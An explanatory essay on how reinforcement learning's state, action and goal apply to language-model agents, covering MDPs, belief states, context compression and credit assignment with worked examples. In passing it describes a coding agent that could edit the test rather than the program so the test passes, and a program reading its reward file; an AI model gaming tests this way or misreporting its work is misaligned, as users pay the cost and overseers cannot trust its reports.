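# State, action and goal for a language model that acts through text

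## Reinforcement learning and text generation: the basic notions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The program is called the agent, everything it interacts with is called the environment, and the reward is a number. A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text, so it can write text one word at a time. AI companies now train language models by reinforcement learning and connect them to tools, so that the text a model writes can run a program or change a file.

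Reinforcement learning describes an agent by its states, actions and rewards, and researchers have stated a good deal of AI safety theory in those terms. The states and actions are easy to identify for a robot arm, where the state is the latest reading of the joints' positions and speeds, and the actions are the motor voltages. They are harder to identify for a language model, because each word it writes becomes part of its next input, which also contains the instruction that sets its task. To apply a theorem about agents to a language model, one must first decide which parts of the text are the state, the actions and the goal, and that takes some definitions from both reinforcement learning and text generation.

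### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical description of an agent's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a probability distribution over starting states. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to the next state.

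For example, a firm might have one program to sell. The program's state is Broken, Working or Released, and the process ends when the firm releases it. The program starts as Broken with probability 0.8 and as Working with probability 0.2.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | repair | Working (probability 0.5) or Broken (0.5) | −1 |
| Broken | release | Released | +2 |
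| Working | release | Released | +10 |
| Released | none | Released, for ever | 0 |

A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point on, with later rewards scaled down: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. Only the next reward counts when γ = 0, and all rewards have equal weight when γ = 1.

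The value function V(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows its policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a, even if the policy would choose another, and then follows the policy. Both depend on the policy. If the firm's policy is to release whatever it has, and γ = 0.9, then V(Broken) is 2 and V(Working) is 10. Repairing once and then returning to that policy gives Q(Broken, repair) = −1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 4.4, which is more than 2, so the firm should repair. If the policy is changed to always repair in Broken, a failed repair leads back to Broken, so V(Broken) appears on both sides of its equation: V(Broken) = −1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × V(Broken)). The solution is about 6.36. The firm's expected return over the starting distribution is then 0.8 × 6.36 + 0.2 × 10, or about 7.09.

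This policy is optimal because no other policy does better here. Sutton and Barto (2018) explain in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, that every MDP with finitely many states, actions and rewards has at least one policy that equals or beats all others in every state. An agent that knows the Q-function of an optimal policy can act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state, without knowing the transition probabilities. Which policy is optimal depends on the discount γ. If γ is below 0.5, the firm should release the broken program at once. Finding an optimal policy exactly is usually impractical. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that the fastest computers would take thousands of years to solve its equations exactly.

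The Markov property holds when, given the present state and action, the next state and reward don't depend on anything earlier. Sutton and Barto advise treating this as a requirement on the description of the state rather than on the world. For example, if a first repair succeeds less often than later ones because the first attempt rules out some causes, the state "Broken" doesn't include enough information. Splitting it into "Broken, untouched" and "Broken, tried before" restores the Markov property.

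In this framework, the reward also defines the agent's goal. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. They warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, and not only for winning, may capture pieces and lose the game. They also place the computation of the reward outside the agent, even when both are in the same machine. They count whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, and the reward must be beyond the agent's control because it defines the task. This boundary is a convention, and it does not stop a real program from opening the file that computes its reward.

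### When the agent cannot see the state

In an MDP, the agent always knows which state it is in. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) covers the case where it does not. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds a set of observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation given the action taken and the resulting state. The agent receives an observation instead of the state itself.

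Their small example is a corridor of four squares with the goal in the third. The other three squares look exactly alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the wrong way. An agent that does not know which of these three squares it starts in assigns each a probability of one third. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The two observations were identical, but the agent has good reason to be more confident of its position after the second because its history, the record of all actions and observations so far, is different.

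A probability distribution over states, like those three numbers, is called a belief state. If the agent computes it correctly, it contains all the information in the history that is relevant to the present state, so it has the Markov property even though a single observation does not. The full history also has this property, but it grows with every step. Kaelbling and colleagues also point out that a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, since nearly every action does some of both. For example, a programmer runs a test suite mostly to learn something, but the run takes time and may leave files behind.

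### How a language model writes

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context is all the text the model reads before it writes the next token: instructions, its own earlier words, and anything that other programs have put there. For every token in its vocabulary the network computes a score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits u into probabilities:

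pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here τ is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses, with 1 as the neutral value. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the network again on the longer text. Models that write in this way are autoregressive, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a toy case with a vocabulary of four words and the context "So long and thanks for":

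| Next token | Logit | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

A low temperature τ makes the top token more likely, and as τ approaches zero the same context yields the same text every time. A high temperature makes the token probabilities more equal. The network and its logits are the same at every temperature, so two users can see quite different behaviour from one model if their temperature settings differ.

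If the model draws "all", its next input is "So long and thanks for all". In another of Jurafsky and Martin's illustrations, "the" has a probability of 0.77 after this text. The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities at each step, so the probability of "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

The loop ends when the software selects the end-of-sequence token, which is part of the vocabulary and has a probability at each step like any other token. Developers also set a maximum length in case that token never comes up. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) describe the token in MDP terms as the move into an absorbing state, one that the process never leaves and that yields no further reward. In the example of the firm, "Released" was the absorbing state.

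A model that assigns probabilities to the next token given the text so far also already has the form of a policy. Text generation has far more possible states than backgammon, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of only 1,000 tokens.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Training a language model starts with pretraining on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If that token was "all" and the model gave it a probability of 0.44, the loss is 0.82. The training program then adjusts the network to lower the average loss. The model always predicts from the true preceding text, not from its own earlier predictions. The usual next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which applies the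 same loss to a smaller collection of instructions paired with good responses. This teaches the model to answer a question, whereas a model that has only been pretrained might continue it with more questions.

Both methods train the model to imitate existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader assigns each one a reward, and the training program makes well-rewarded responses more probable. A pretrained model already has the form of a policy before anyone defines a reward for it. The grader can be almost anything that produces a number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as the reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the early recipe of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model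 from 2022: about 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. A penalty usually keeps the trained model close to the reference policy, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

The alternative is an automatic check, in which a program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or runs the tests on a piece of code. In the open recipe Tülu 3, training with these checks was a short last stage of about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek made it central to training its R1 model and continued until the results stopped improving. Lambert reports that by 2026 several developers were using a lot of reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each domain, then merging the specialists into one model; Kimi K3 had nine specialists.

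Language-model training usually doesn't discount rewards (γ = 1). So if the only reward is a 1 for success at the end, a model that succeeds after forty attempts gets the same reward as one that succeeds after two, unless the developer penalizes length or cuts the episode short.

### A coding agent at work

An agent built on a language model needs ordinary software around the model. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call this software the harness. It assembles the context, runs the tools that the model's text calls for, and loops until the task is done. In the training system that *VerlTool* (2025) presents, each tool has its own stop tokens. When the model writes one, generation pauses, the tool runs, and its output enters the context as observation tokens, which come from outside the model. The model then continues from the longer text. *RLFactory*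 (2025), another such system, leaves the observation tokens out of the training loss because the model did not write them.

In the following transcript, a user has asked a coding agent to make a failing test pass. The program `cart.py` adds up the prices in a shopping cart, and the test checks that it applies a 10 per cent discount. Both files are in a folder the agent can edit.

| Line | Written by | Text |
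|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | The test in `test_cart.py` fails. Make it pass. |
| 2 | Model (thought) | First find out how it fails. |
| 3 | Model (tool call) | Run the tests. |
| 4 | Tool | 1 failed: expected 90, got 100 |
| 5 | Model (tool call) | Edit `cart.py`: subtract the discount from the total. |
| 6 | Tool | File saved. |
| 7 | Model (tool call) | Run the tests. |
| 8 | Tool | 1 passed |
| 9 | Model (report) | The total ignored the discount. The program now subtracts it, and the test passes. |

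In line 5 the model could also have edited `test_cart.py` to change the expected 90 to 100. Lines 6 and 8 would read the same, and customers would still pay too much.

Published papers differ on how to fit such a transcript into the definitions. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports inconsistent terminology across the field. *ProgAgent* (2026) includes both the files in the agent's workspace and the history of the interaction in the state. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), a study of research agents, the state is the task prompt and the conversation so far, without the files, and a reasoning step such as line 2 is an action. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the model produces its reasoning first, and "action" refers only to what the environment executes, which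 here begins with line 3. The goal in that paper is a plain-language description, like line 1, while the training maximises a reward.

Is this agent's state the transcript alone, or the transcript plus the two files on the disk? Is its action a single token of line 5, the whole edit, or everything from line 2 to line 9? Is its goal given by the user's sentence, by the "1 passed" in line 8, or by a number that a grader computes afterwards and that never appears in the transcript?

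## State: the text so far and the world behind it

If the coding agent had no tools, it could change nothing but its own text, and there would be no other candidate for its state. Researchers call the usual description of this case the token-level MDP. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, match it to text generation component by component:

| Component | In plain text generation |
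|---|---|
| Starting state s₀ | The prompt x |
| State sₜ | (x, y₁, …, yₜ), the prompt and the tokens written so far |
| Action aₜ | yₜ₊₁, the next token |
| Transition | sₜ₊₁ = (x, y₁, …, yₜ, yₜ₊₁), with probability 1 |
| Reward | Usually 0 until the response ends, then a single number |
| Discount γ | Usually 1 |
| Policy | The model's next-token probabilities |

In the example of the firm, a repair could fail, but here the software always adds the token it has drawn to the end of the text. All the randomness is therefore in the policy, and the rules of this MDP are completely known, apart from the reward.

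The state has to be the whole text so far. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out that if the latest word in a text is "brown", that word alone would not be a Markov state, because it leaves out too much of the history. With the whole text as the state, the Markov property holds trivially, because the state already contains everything earlier in the text that the next state and the reward could depend on.

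### The tree of texts

Each state after the prompt in this MDP has exactly one predecessor, the same text without its last token. The states therefore form a tree, with the prompt as the root and a branch for every possible next token. No state occurs twice in one response, and two responses to the same prompt share only the states in their common opening. A model that writes "wait, that's wrong" and starts again does not return to an earlier state, because the failed attempt is still in the text. The firm's program, by contrast, could return to Broken after a failed repair, and each visit gave the firm more evidence about that state's value. The tree shape also matters for theorems about power-seeking, which compare how many outcomes an agent can still reach.

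For example, a longer proof might need the lemma that n² is divisible by 4 whenever n is even. One response reads "Since n is even, n = 2k, so n² = 4k²." Another reads "Write n as 2k. Squaring gives 4k²." A mathematician could continue the proof in the same way from either. But in the token-level MDP they are different states with separate values, and no text that extends one also extends the other. If the first response later receives a reward, it doesn't follow from the definition that the second would too.

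Texts that differ only in wording pass through the same weights, so an update that makes a good continuation more probable after one will usually do so after the other. How far this generalisation extends is an empirical question, and it can go too far. For example, the network can generalise between two proofs that differ by one minus sign, even though only one of them is correct.

In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) argue that relying on the network for this is inefficient, and that training should supply a more compact state. For mathematics, they suggest using the lemmas established so far, which would put the two responses above in the same state. For debugging, they suggest the current code and its latest logs.

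### Experiments with a compact state

Yuan and Xie started with a toy problem, a combination lock with ten positions in a row and two possible actions at each. The correct action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They trained two small networks that were not language models. One received the current position and learned the combination within 30,000 training steps. The other received the list of all actions so far and had not reached the end after 800,000 steps. The lock has only ten positions, but there are 1,024 possible lists of ten actions.

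They then trained language models on three kinds of puzzle: Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto marked squares) and Futoshiki (filling a grid without repeats while obeying "greater than" signs). The model gave one move at a time and received a reward of 1 if it solved the puzzle. Each model read the puzzle in one of three formats. At test time a separate network, trained to predict the next board, replaced the real puzzle program. The table gives the average success rate in per cent over 128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles:

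| Model | What it reads | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Starting board and list of moves | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | All boards and moves so far | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Starting board and list of moves | 0.0 | 1.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Current board only | 86.0 | 89.7 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | All boards and moves so far | 83.0 | 43.6 | 67.4 |

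The models that did worst had to reconstruct the current board from the starting board and the moves, which together determine it. Models that read all the boards, including the current one, as well as the moves still did worse than models that read only the current board. On Sokoban, reinforcement learning reduced the share of puzzles that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in 128 attempts from 22% to 4% when the model was given the list of moves. When it was given the current board, the share rose from 28% to 81%.

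Part of the difficulty is working out which moves deserve credit for a single reward at the end. When Yuan and Xie gave the training program the exact merit of every move instead, Qwen3-4B reached 54.8% on Futoshiki with the list of moves and 64.8% with the current board, a far smaller gap. But Qwen2.5-3B solved only 0.2% of a set of easier Sokoban puzzles with the list of moves, against 94.2% with the board. Yuan and Xie attribute the remaining difference to generalisation, since a model that reads moves has to learn that different sequences lead to the same board. In supervised training on example solutions, models that read the full record did about as well as models that read only the current board, and sometimes better.

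They also tested what information the models trained on the full record used. Without the current board, these models solved almost no puzzles. With only the current board, Qwen3-4B fell from 89.1% to 39.2% on Sudoku, from 44.2% to 26.6% on Futoshiki, and from 58.2% to just 3.1% on Sokoban. Yuan and Xie conclude that the models rely mainly on the current state, which fits the Sudoku and Futoshiki results better than the Sokoban result.

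A bigger reservation about applying all this to current models is that Yuan and Xie switched off the models' written reasoning, because with it Qwen3-4B worked out future boards in its own text. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the state, but a reasoning model can make up for a bad state by writing down the current board, which puts a compact state into its context. The results show that reconstructing a state from a list of moves without writing it down is hard to learn. They don't show how much of that difficulty remains when a model can write down the board.

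The theoretical argument compares two upper limits on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one in a task of H steps. The limit for a learner that reads the history of its actions is

H·ε_opt + H·√C·ε_stat

and the limit for a learner that reads a state computed by an imperfect predictor is

H·ε_opt + H·√C·ε_stat + 2H³·ε_P

Here ε_opt is the optimisation error, ε_stat is the error in estimating how good each action is, and ε_P is the predictor's chance of a mistake at each step. C measures coverage, and is large when the best policy often goes through points that the policy in training rarely reaches. A "point" is a complete sequence of actions for the learner that reads histories, but only one state and one action for the learner that reads states.

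The Sudokus in the experiment had six blank cells, which a player can fill in 720 orders. Suppose the policy in training always writes correct digits but picks cells at random, and the best policy fills them in one fixed order. Then √C is about 27 for complete sequences and about 8 for boards. With twelve blanks, the figures are about 22,000 and 74. The disadvantage of the compact state is the last term. In a task of ten steps, a predictor that is wrong once in a thousand steps can add as much as 2 to the shortfall, when the agent could earn at most 10.

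These are upper limits, so a larger limit doesn't prove the learner will do worse. Yuan and Xie's proof also assumes that each action has only one possible result, which is true of puzzles and file edits but not of a website that other people are using.

### Carrying a bounded text forward

The full text also has a practical drawback, which is that it keeps growing. Most language models compare each new token with all earlier ones, so doubling a response's length roughly quadruples that computation. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz et al., 2025) changes the transition and leaves the network as it was. In its training environment, Delethink, a model reasons for about 8,000 tokens. The software then deletes everything except the question, the first hundred tokens of reasoning and the last 4,000 or so, and the model continues from there. Five rounds allow 24,000 tokens of reasoning,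 although the model never has more than about 8,000 of them in its context at once.

The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model has to learn to put whatever it will need later in the part of the text that is kept. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained this way, matched or beat the same model trained with an uncut context of 24,000 tokens on three sets of competition problems. It also kept improving when Aghajohari and colleagues let it reason for 128,000 tokens, while the model trained on uncut text levelled off. They estimate that training with reasoning that averages around 96,000 tokens would take 7 months on one H100 processor, instead of 27 with uncut text.

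The text left after a cut is a Markov state in one sense, because the model reads nothing else when it produces the next token. But Yuan and Xie use a stricter test, which requires that whenever two histories shorten to the same text, the probabilities of everything that can happen afterwards, including the rewards, are also the same. Shortening a text doesn't guarantee this, and Delethink fails the test in a small way. An answer still unfinished after the last round gets no reward, so the same text has a higher expected reward in round two than in round five, but the text doesn't include the round number. Aghajohari and colleagues saw a related effect when a model that had not been trained with Delethink reasoned for longer after they shortened the rounds. They suspect this was because the model had no indication of how much it had already written.

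Some tasks also need more memory than the cut allows. A crossword solver, for example, has to keep the whole grid of answers found so far. Aghajohari and colleagues chose crosswords as a stress test, and models without special training showed clear limits on them.

Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, turn the question of what to keep into a training signal. If C is the full context and S a short replacement, they look for an S that gives

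π(next text | S) ≈ π(next text | C)

A second model writes the summary, and its reward is higher when the summary changes the first model's predictions less. No one has to supply correct answers.

They tried this on a prompt with 64 separate multiplications, such as a three-digit number times a two-digit one. With an uncut context, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got 46.9% right. Its accuracy fell steadily to under 5% on the last problems, even though these didn't depend on the earlier ones. In the other runs, the software cut the text to at most 256 tokens every 2,048 tokens. Accuracy was 74.0% when it kept the last 256 tokens, 72.9% with summaries from an untrained model, 82.2% with summaries from the trained model, and 87.5% with notes that a fixed rule wrote to state the finished problems and the current one.

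The uncut text contained everything in the notes and more, so it was a good state for an ideal reader, but this network could not use it well. The untrained summaries often read like a single complete exercise, so the model solved that exercise and stopped. Only 51.8% of them mentioned which problems were finished, compared with 90.0% of the trained ones.

A summary satisfies Cao and Xie's condition if it leads the model to do what it would have done with the full text, even when that is a mistake. Cao and Xie reduce the risk of preserving mistakes by taking their training signal from short contexts, where the model is still reliable.

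Other systems rebuild the context from structured records. *Canvas-of-Thought* (2026) throws away the reasoning after each round and keeps a structured record of the work, the list of actions and the latest criticism. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), which deals with documents too long for the context, the state is a memory bank with a summary, the current passage and a short history that the software clears from time to time.

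### Tools and the hidden part of the state

Once the model can use tools, the state includes more than the text. *ProgAgent* splits it into a world state, which contains databases, files and tools, and a text state, which contains instructions, observations and the agent's own words. The policy reads only the text state, while the program that computes the reward checks both. Line 5 of the coding agent's transcript changes both states, because the edit alters a file on disk and the tool call becomes part of the text.

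When an agent can't observe the full state of the world, its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) defines one for a simulated online shop whose actual state is hidden from the agent. Each observation is the current web page with the task instruction, and each action is a piece of text, such as a search or a click on "buy now". The agent chooses each action based on the history hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ).

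While the model is writing, the transition is still concatenation. After a tool call, the software appends observation tokens, whose probabilities depend on the world. If b(w) is the probability of world state w given the history, the next observation o after action a has the probability

P(o | history, a) = Σ_w b(w) · P(o | w, a)

The complete transcript still has the Markov property, as a full history does in any POMDP, but its transitions are no longer known in advance. Two runs can produce identical transcripts but leave different files behind. If the grader inspects the files, the transcript determines only the expected reward.

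The probabilities b(w) are the agent's belief state. Suppose the coding agent did not read all of `cart.py` before its edit and doesn't know whether the variable `discount` holds a tenth of the total or the fixed number 10. It assigns a probability of 0.85 to the tenth, 0.05 to the fixed number, and 0.10 to a slip in the edit that leaves the total unchanged. The test uses a total of 100, so it passes with either kind of discount and fails after a slip. After the agent reads "1 passed", the probabilities are 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94, for the tenth and about 0.06 for the fixed number. A second test with a total of 200 would show which discount the code uses, and the agent can use its belief state to help decide whether that test is worth the time.

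An agent built on a language model doesn't normally have a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world. It has the transcript, from which an ideal reasoner could calculate them. In *Sparsity Is Necessary*, Majumdar (2026) treats what the network computes from the transcript as an approximate belief state, and derives a bound on the loss that grows in proportion to the approximation's error. The bound does not give the size of that error for a particular network.

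*PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) replaces the transcript with notes that the model helps to maintain. The notes contain the user's request, the current stage of the task, the actions already tried at this stage, the actions now available and a few saved observations. At each step, the model decides whether to save the last observation, updates the stage and chooses an action. Jiang and colleagues call the notes a belief state but say they are not a probability distribution over hidden states. In the shopping cart example, the notes might include "test passes" but nothing to represent the remaining 6%.

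On eight environments from the AgentGym benchmark, Jiang and colleagues' agent completed 81.0% of tasks. The best earlier agent trained on the same data completed 65.4%, and the 23.9% improvement in the paper's abstract is relative to that figure. Their agent needed 9.5 steps on average, compared with 13.0 for an earlier agent. Better training examples seem to account for most of the improvement. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, an agent that read the full history went from completing 48.5% of tasks to 84.5% when they trained it on actions that advanced the task. Switching from the full history to the notes then raised this to 90.0% and halved the text the model had to read.

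The notes must contain different information for different tasks. In Wordle, a word-guessing game, the agent needed its earlier guesses and the feedback on them. In ALFWorld, it could manage without earlier observations but needed to know which actions it had tried. It is therefore hard to write one rule for summarising every transcript.

Another way to shorten the text is to leave information in the world and look it up when needed. *ProgAgent* has the model write programs that call the tools and store the results as variables, so that only what a program prints goes into the context. When the databases and files were small, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 95% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. When they were about eight times as large, with the same instructions, it solved 42% if all tool outputs went into the context and above 90% if they stayed in variables. This comparison somewhat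 overstates the benefit of variables, because the researchers kept only tasks that this model could sometimes solve with them. The drop from 95% to 42% is more informative, because the tasks stayed the same and only the amount of text grew.

### Is the transcript still a sufficient state?

What counts as the state depends on what it is used for. To predict the network's next token, the tokens in its context are enough. To judge whether the agent is making the best decision it could, one has to consider everything it has seen and done. To predict the result of a grader that checks the disk, one has to know what is on the disk.

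Suppose a colleague restores the old `cart.py` just after line 8. The transcript does not change, so the model writes its report in line 9 with the same probabilities as before. The report is now false, and a grader that runs the test again gives it 0. The transcript is still sufficient for the agent's decision, in the technical sense that the agent has no other information. But a careful agent would treat "1 passed" as evidence about the moment the test ran. Whether that evidence is out of date depends on who else can edit the folder and how much time has passed, and the transcript contains no times. If the report matters, the agent should run the test again just before writing it.

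Now suppose nobody touches the files, but the harness deletes everything before line 7 to save space. The remaining lines show a test run and "1 passed". The same lines would remain if the agent had edited the test instead of the program. The deletion has merged two branches of the tree that should have stayed separate, because customers pay the right price in one history and too much in the other. The shortened text is still enough to predict the next token, but not to write an honest report.

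A summary has the same defect if it reads "discount fixed, test passes" in both histories. "Changed `cart.py`, left the test alone" would distinguish them. The summary must also be accurate, because the model will keep reading any mistake in it. The coding agent can open both files and check, but a model that reasons without tools has no similar way to recover its deleted thoughts.

The opposite problem arises when one string has two tokenisations. A vocabulary may contain "cart" as one token and also "c" and "art". The user sees the same word and the file on disk is the same either way, but these are different states in the token-level MDP, and the network generally computes different next-token probabilities for them. Software that saves a response as text and later tokenises it again can therefore put the model in a state it never reached. If a training program does this, it calculates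 probabilities for tokens the model did not sample.

*The Pensieve Paradigm* (2026) distinguishes the record of an interaction from the prompt. A template produces the prompt by turning the record into tokens and adding instructions and tool descriptions. A different template formats the same record as a different text, and the network may respond differently to it.

While a model writes, the software stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it does not have to compute them again. As long as the weights stay fixed, the tokens in the context determine what the cache contains, so it adds nothing to the state.

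That changes if the software deletes some text but keeps results that the network computed while the text was there. In Delethink, the cached results for the last 4,000 tokens of a round depend partly on the reasoning that the software is about to delete. Aghajohari and colleagues therefore clear the cache at every cut, and the network processes the surviving tokens again as part of the new prompt. If they kept the old results, two identical texts could lead to different probabilities for the next token, and the cache would have to count as part of the state.

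## Action: a token, a response or a turn

Researchers use three different units of action for language models. If the state is the text so far, the obvious action is the next token. A programmer watching the coding agent would count a file edit as an action, and a grader that gives one score at the end treats everything the model wrote as a single action. A result that holds for one unit may not hold for the others.

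*CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) defines two formulations. In the token-level Markov decision process, each token is an action. In the response-level formulation, the state is the prompt alone, the whole response is one action, and the episode then ends. A problem with one choice per episode and some information to base it on is called a contextual bandit. *SLAT* (2026), which presents a method for shortening models' reasoning, uses the response-level formulation and defines its action space as the set of possible output sequences.

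In the turn-level formulation, one message or tool call is one action, and the reply to it is the next observation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formulation for simulated households and science experiments, where the instruction, actions and observations are all text but the true state of the environment is hidden.

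Suppose the five lines that the model wrote in the coding agent's transcript contain 150 tokens:

| Unit of action | What the model has read when it chooses | Actions in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Token | All the text so far | 150: the tokens of lines 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 |
| Turn | All the text up to the last reply from outside | 4: lines 2 and 3 together, line 5, line 7, line 9 |
| Response | The user's request in line 1 | 1: everything the model wrote |

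The last row fits badly, because the model had also read the test's output in line 4 before it wrote line 5. The response-level formulation suits answers that a model writes in one go.

### The gradient they share

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses policy gradients. The training program estimates in which direction to change the network's weights so that the expected reward J rises. For a response y to a prompt x with reward R, that direction is

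∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

For the text "all the" from the earlier example, the logarithms of 0.44 and 0.77 are −0.82 and −0.26, which add up to −1.08, the logarithm of 0.34. Putting the sum into the first formula gives the token-level gradient, in which the final reward multiplies every token's term. With a single reward at the end, the plain policy gradient is therefore the same whether a response counts as one action or as 500. The same holds for turns, and Zhen and colleagues compute the log-probability of an agent's action by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens.

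A theorem in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) extends this to tokens that earn separate rewards. If the response's reward is the sum of the token rewards, discounted or not, response-level rewards alone give an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient. This is because rewards from before a token are already fixed when the software draws that token, so they act as a baseline, a number added to or subtracted from the reward that doesn't depend on the token drawn. *ARCA* (2026) explains that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged but can reduce the estimate's variance, which is how much it differs from sample to sample.

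*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024), an early method for training agents over many turns, gives a similar equivalence for values. It pads every turn to L tokens and replaces a discount of γ per turn with γ^(1/L) per token. With γ = 0.95 and turns of 64 tokens, the discount per token is about 0.9992. A policy then has the same value at the start of each turn in both formulations, up to a constant factor that doesn't affect comparisons between policies. The token-level values are smaller by this factor because a reward that arrives with the last token of a turn is L − 1 tokens away from the turn's start.

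### Credit for the steps of a response

These equalities hold on average over many samples. But a training run has only a few samples for each prompt, so it matters a lot how the run divides the credit for a good result among the actions that led to it.

The quantity to estimate is the advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, estimates it without a value function. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards r:

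Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Every token of response i gets the same advantage Âᵢ. If four responses to a mathematics problem score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each token of the successful response gets an advantage of 1.73, and each token of the other three gets −0.58.

Suppose the successful response restated the problem, found a useful substitution and then did the arithmetic. If one knew the model's chance of success at each point, one could give each step credit for the change it made:

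| Step | Chance of success before | Chance after | Value-based credit | Group-relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.73 |
| Find the substitution | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.73 |
| Do the arithmetic | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.73 |

The value-based credits add up to 0.75, which is the reward minus the group's mean. GRPO divides this total by the standard deviation and gives the result to every step, so the restatement gets as much credit as the substitution. But if the three failed responses began with the same restatement, its tokens also get −0.58 from each of them, and the four updates cancel. Giving every step the same credit is right on average but noisy, and a longer response adds more noise because it has more steps.

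Value-based credit requires an estimate of the chance of success partway through a response. PPO, an older method, trains a second network, the critic, to predict this chance. Other methods sample several continuations from each point, or train a process reward model that scores each step of the reasoning. All of these require computation or human labour. Yang and colleagues found that methods without a critic dominate current practice, and that nearly all methods assign credit from the full return of complete responses.

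Zhou and colleagues combine turns and tokens. Their critic learns the value of whole turns, and every token in a turn gets that turn's advantage. In their worst-case analysis, the error bound for a token-level critic is γ√L times as large for turns of L tokens, or about 7.6 times when L = 64 and γ = 0.95. They tested the method on Twenty Questions, where GPT-2, a small model, had to guess a word from a list of 157 and lost a point for each question. Token-level PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average score of about −17, while their method needed fewer than 1,000. The choice of unit explains only part of this gap, because their method also reuses data from earlier versions of the policy, which PPO discards.

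### Discounting, clipping and exploration

A discount of 0.999 per token reduces a later reward by 10% after a 100-token message and by 86% after a 2,000-token one. A discount per turn reduces the reward by the same fraction in both cases. An agent that can either think for longer or run another test therefore has different incentives under the two discounts, even if the reward is the same. The response-level formulation has only one step, so there is no later reward to discount. Setting the discount γ to 1, as is usual, removes the difference between the per-token and per-turn discounts.

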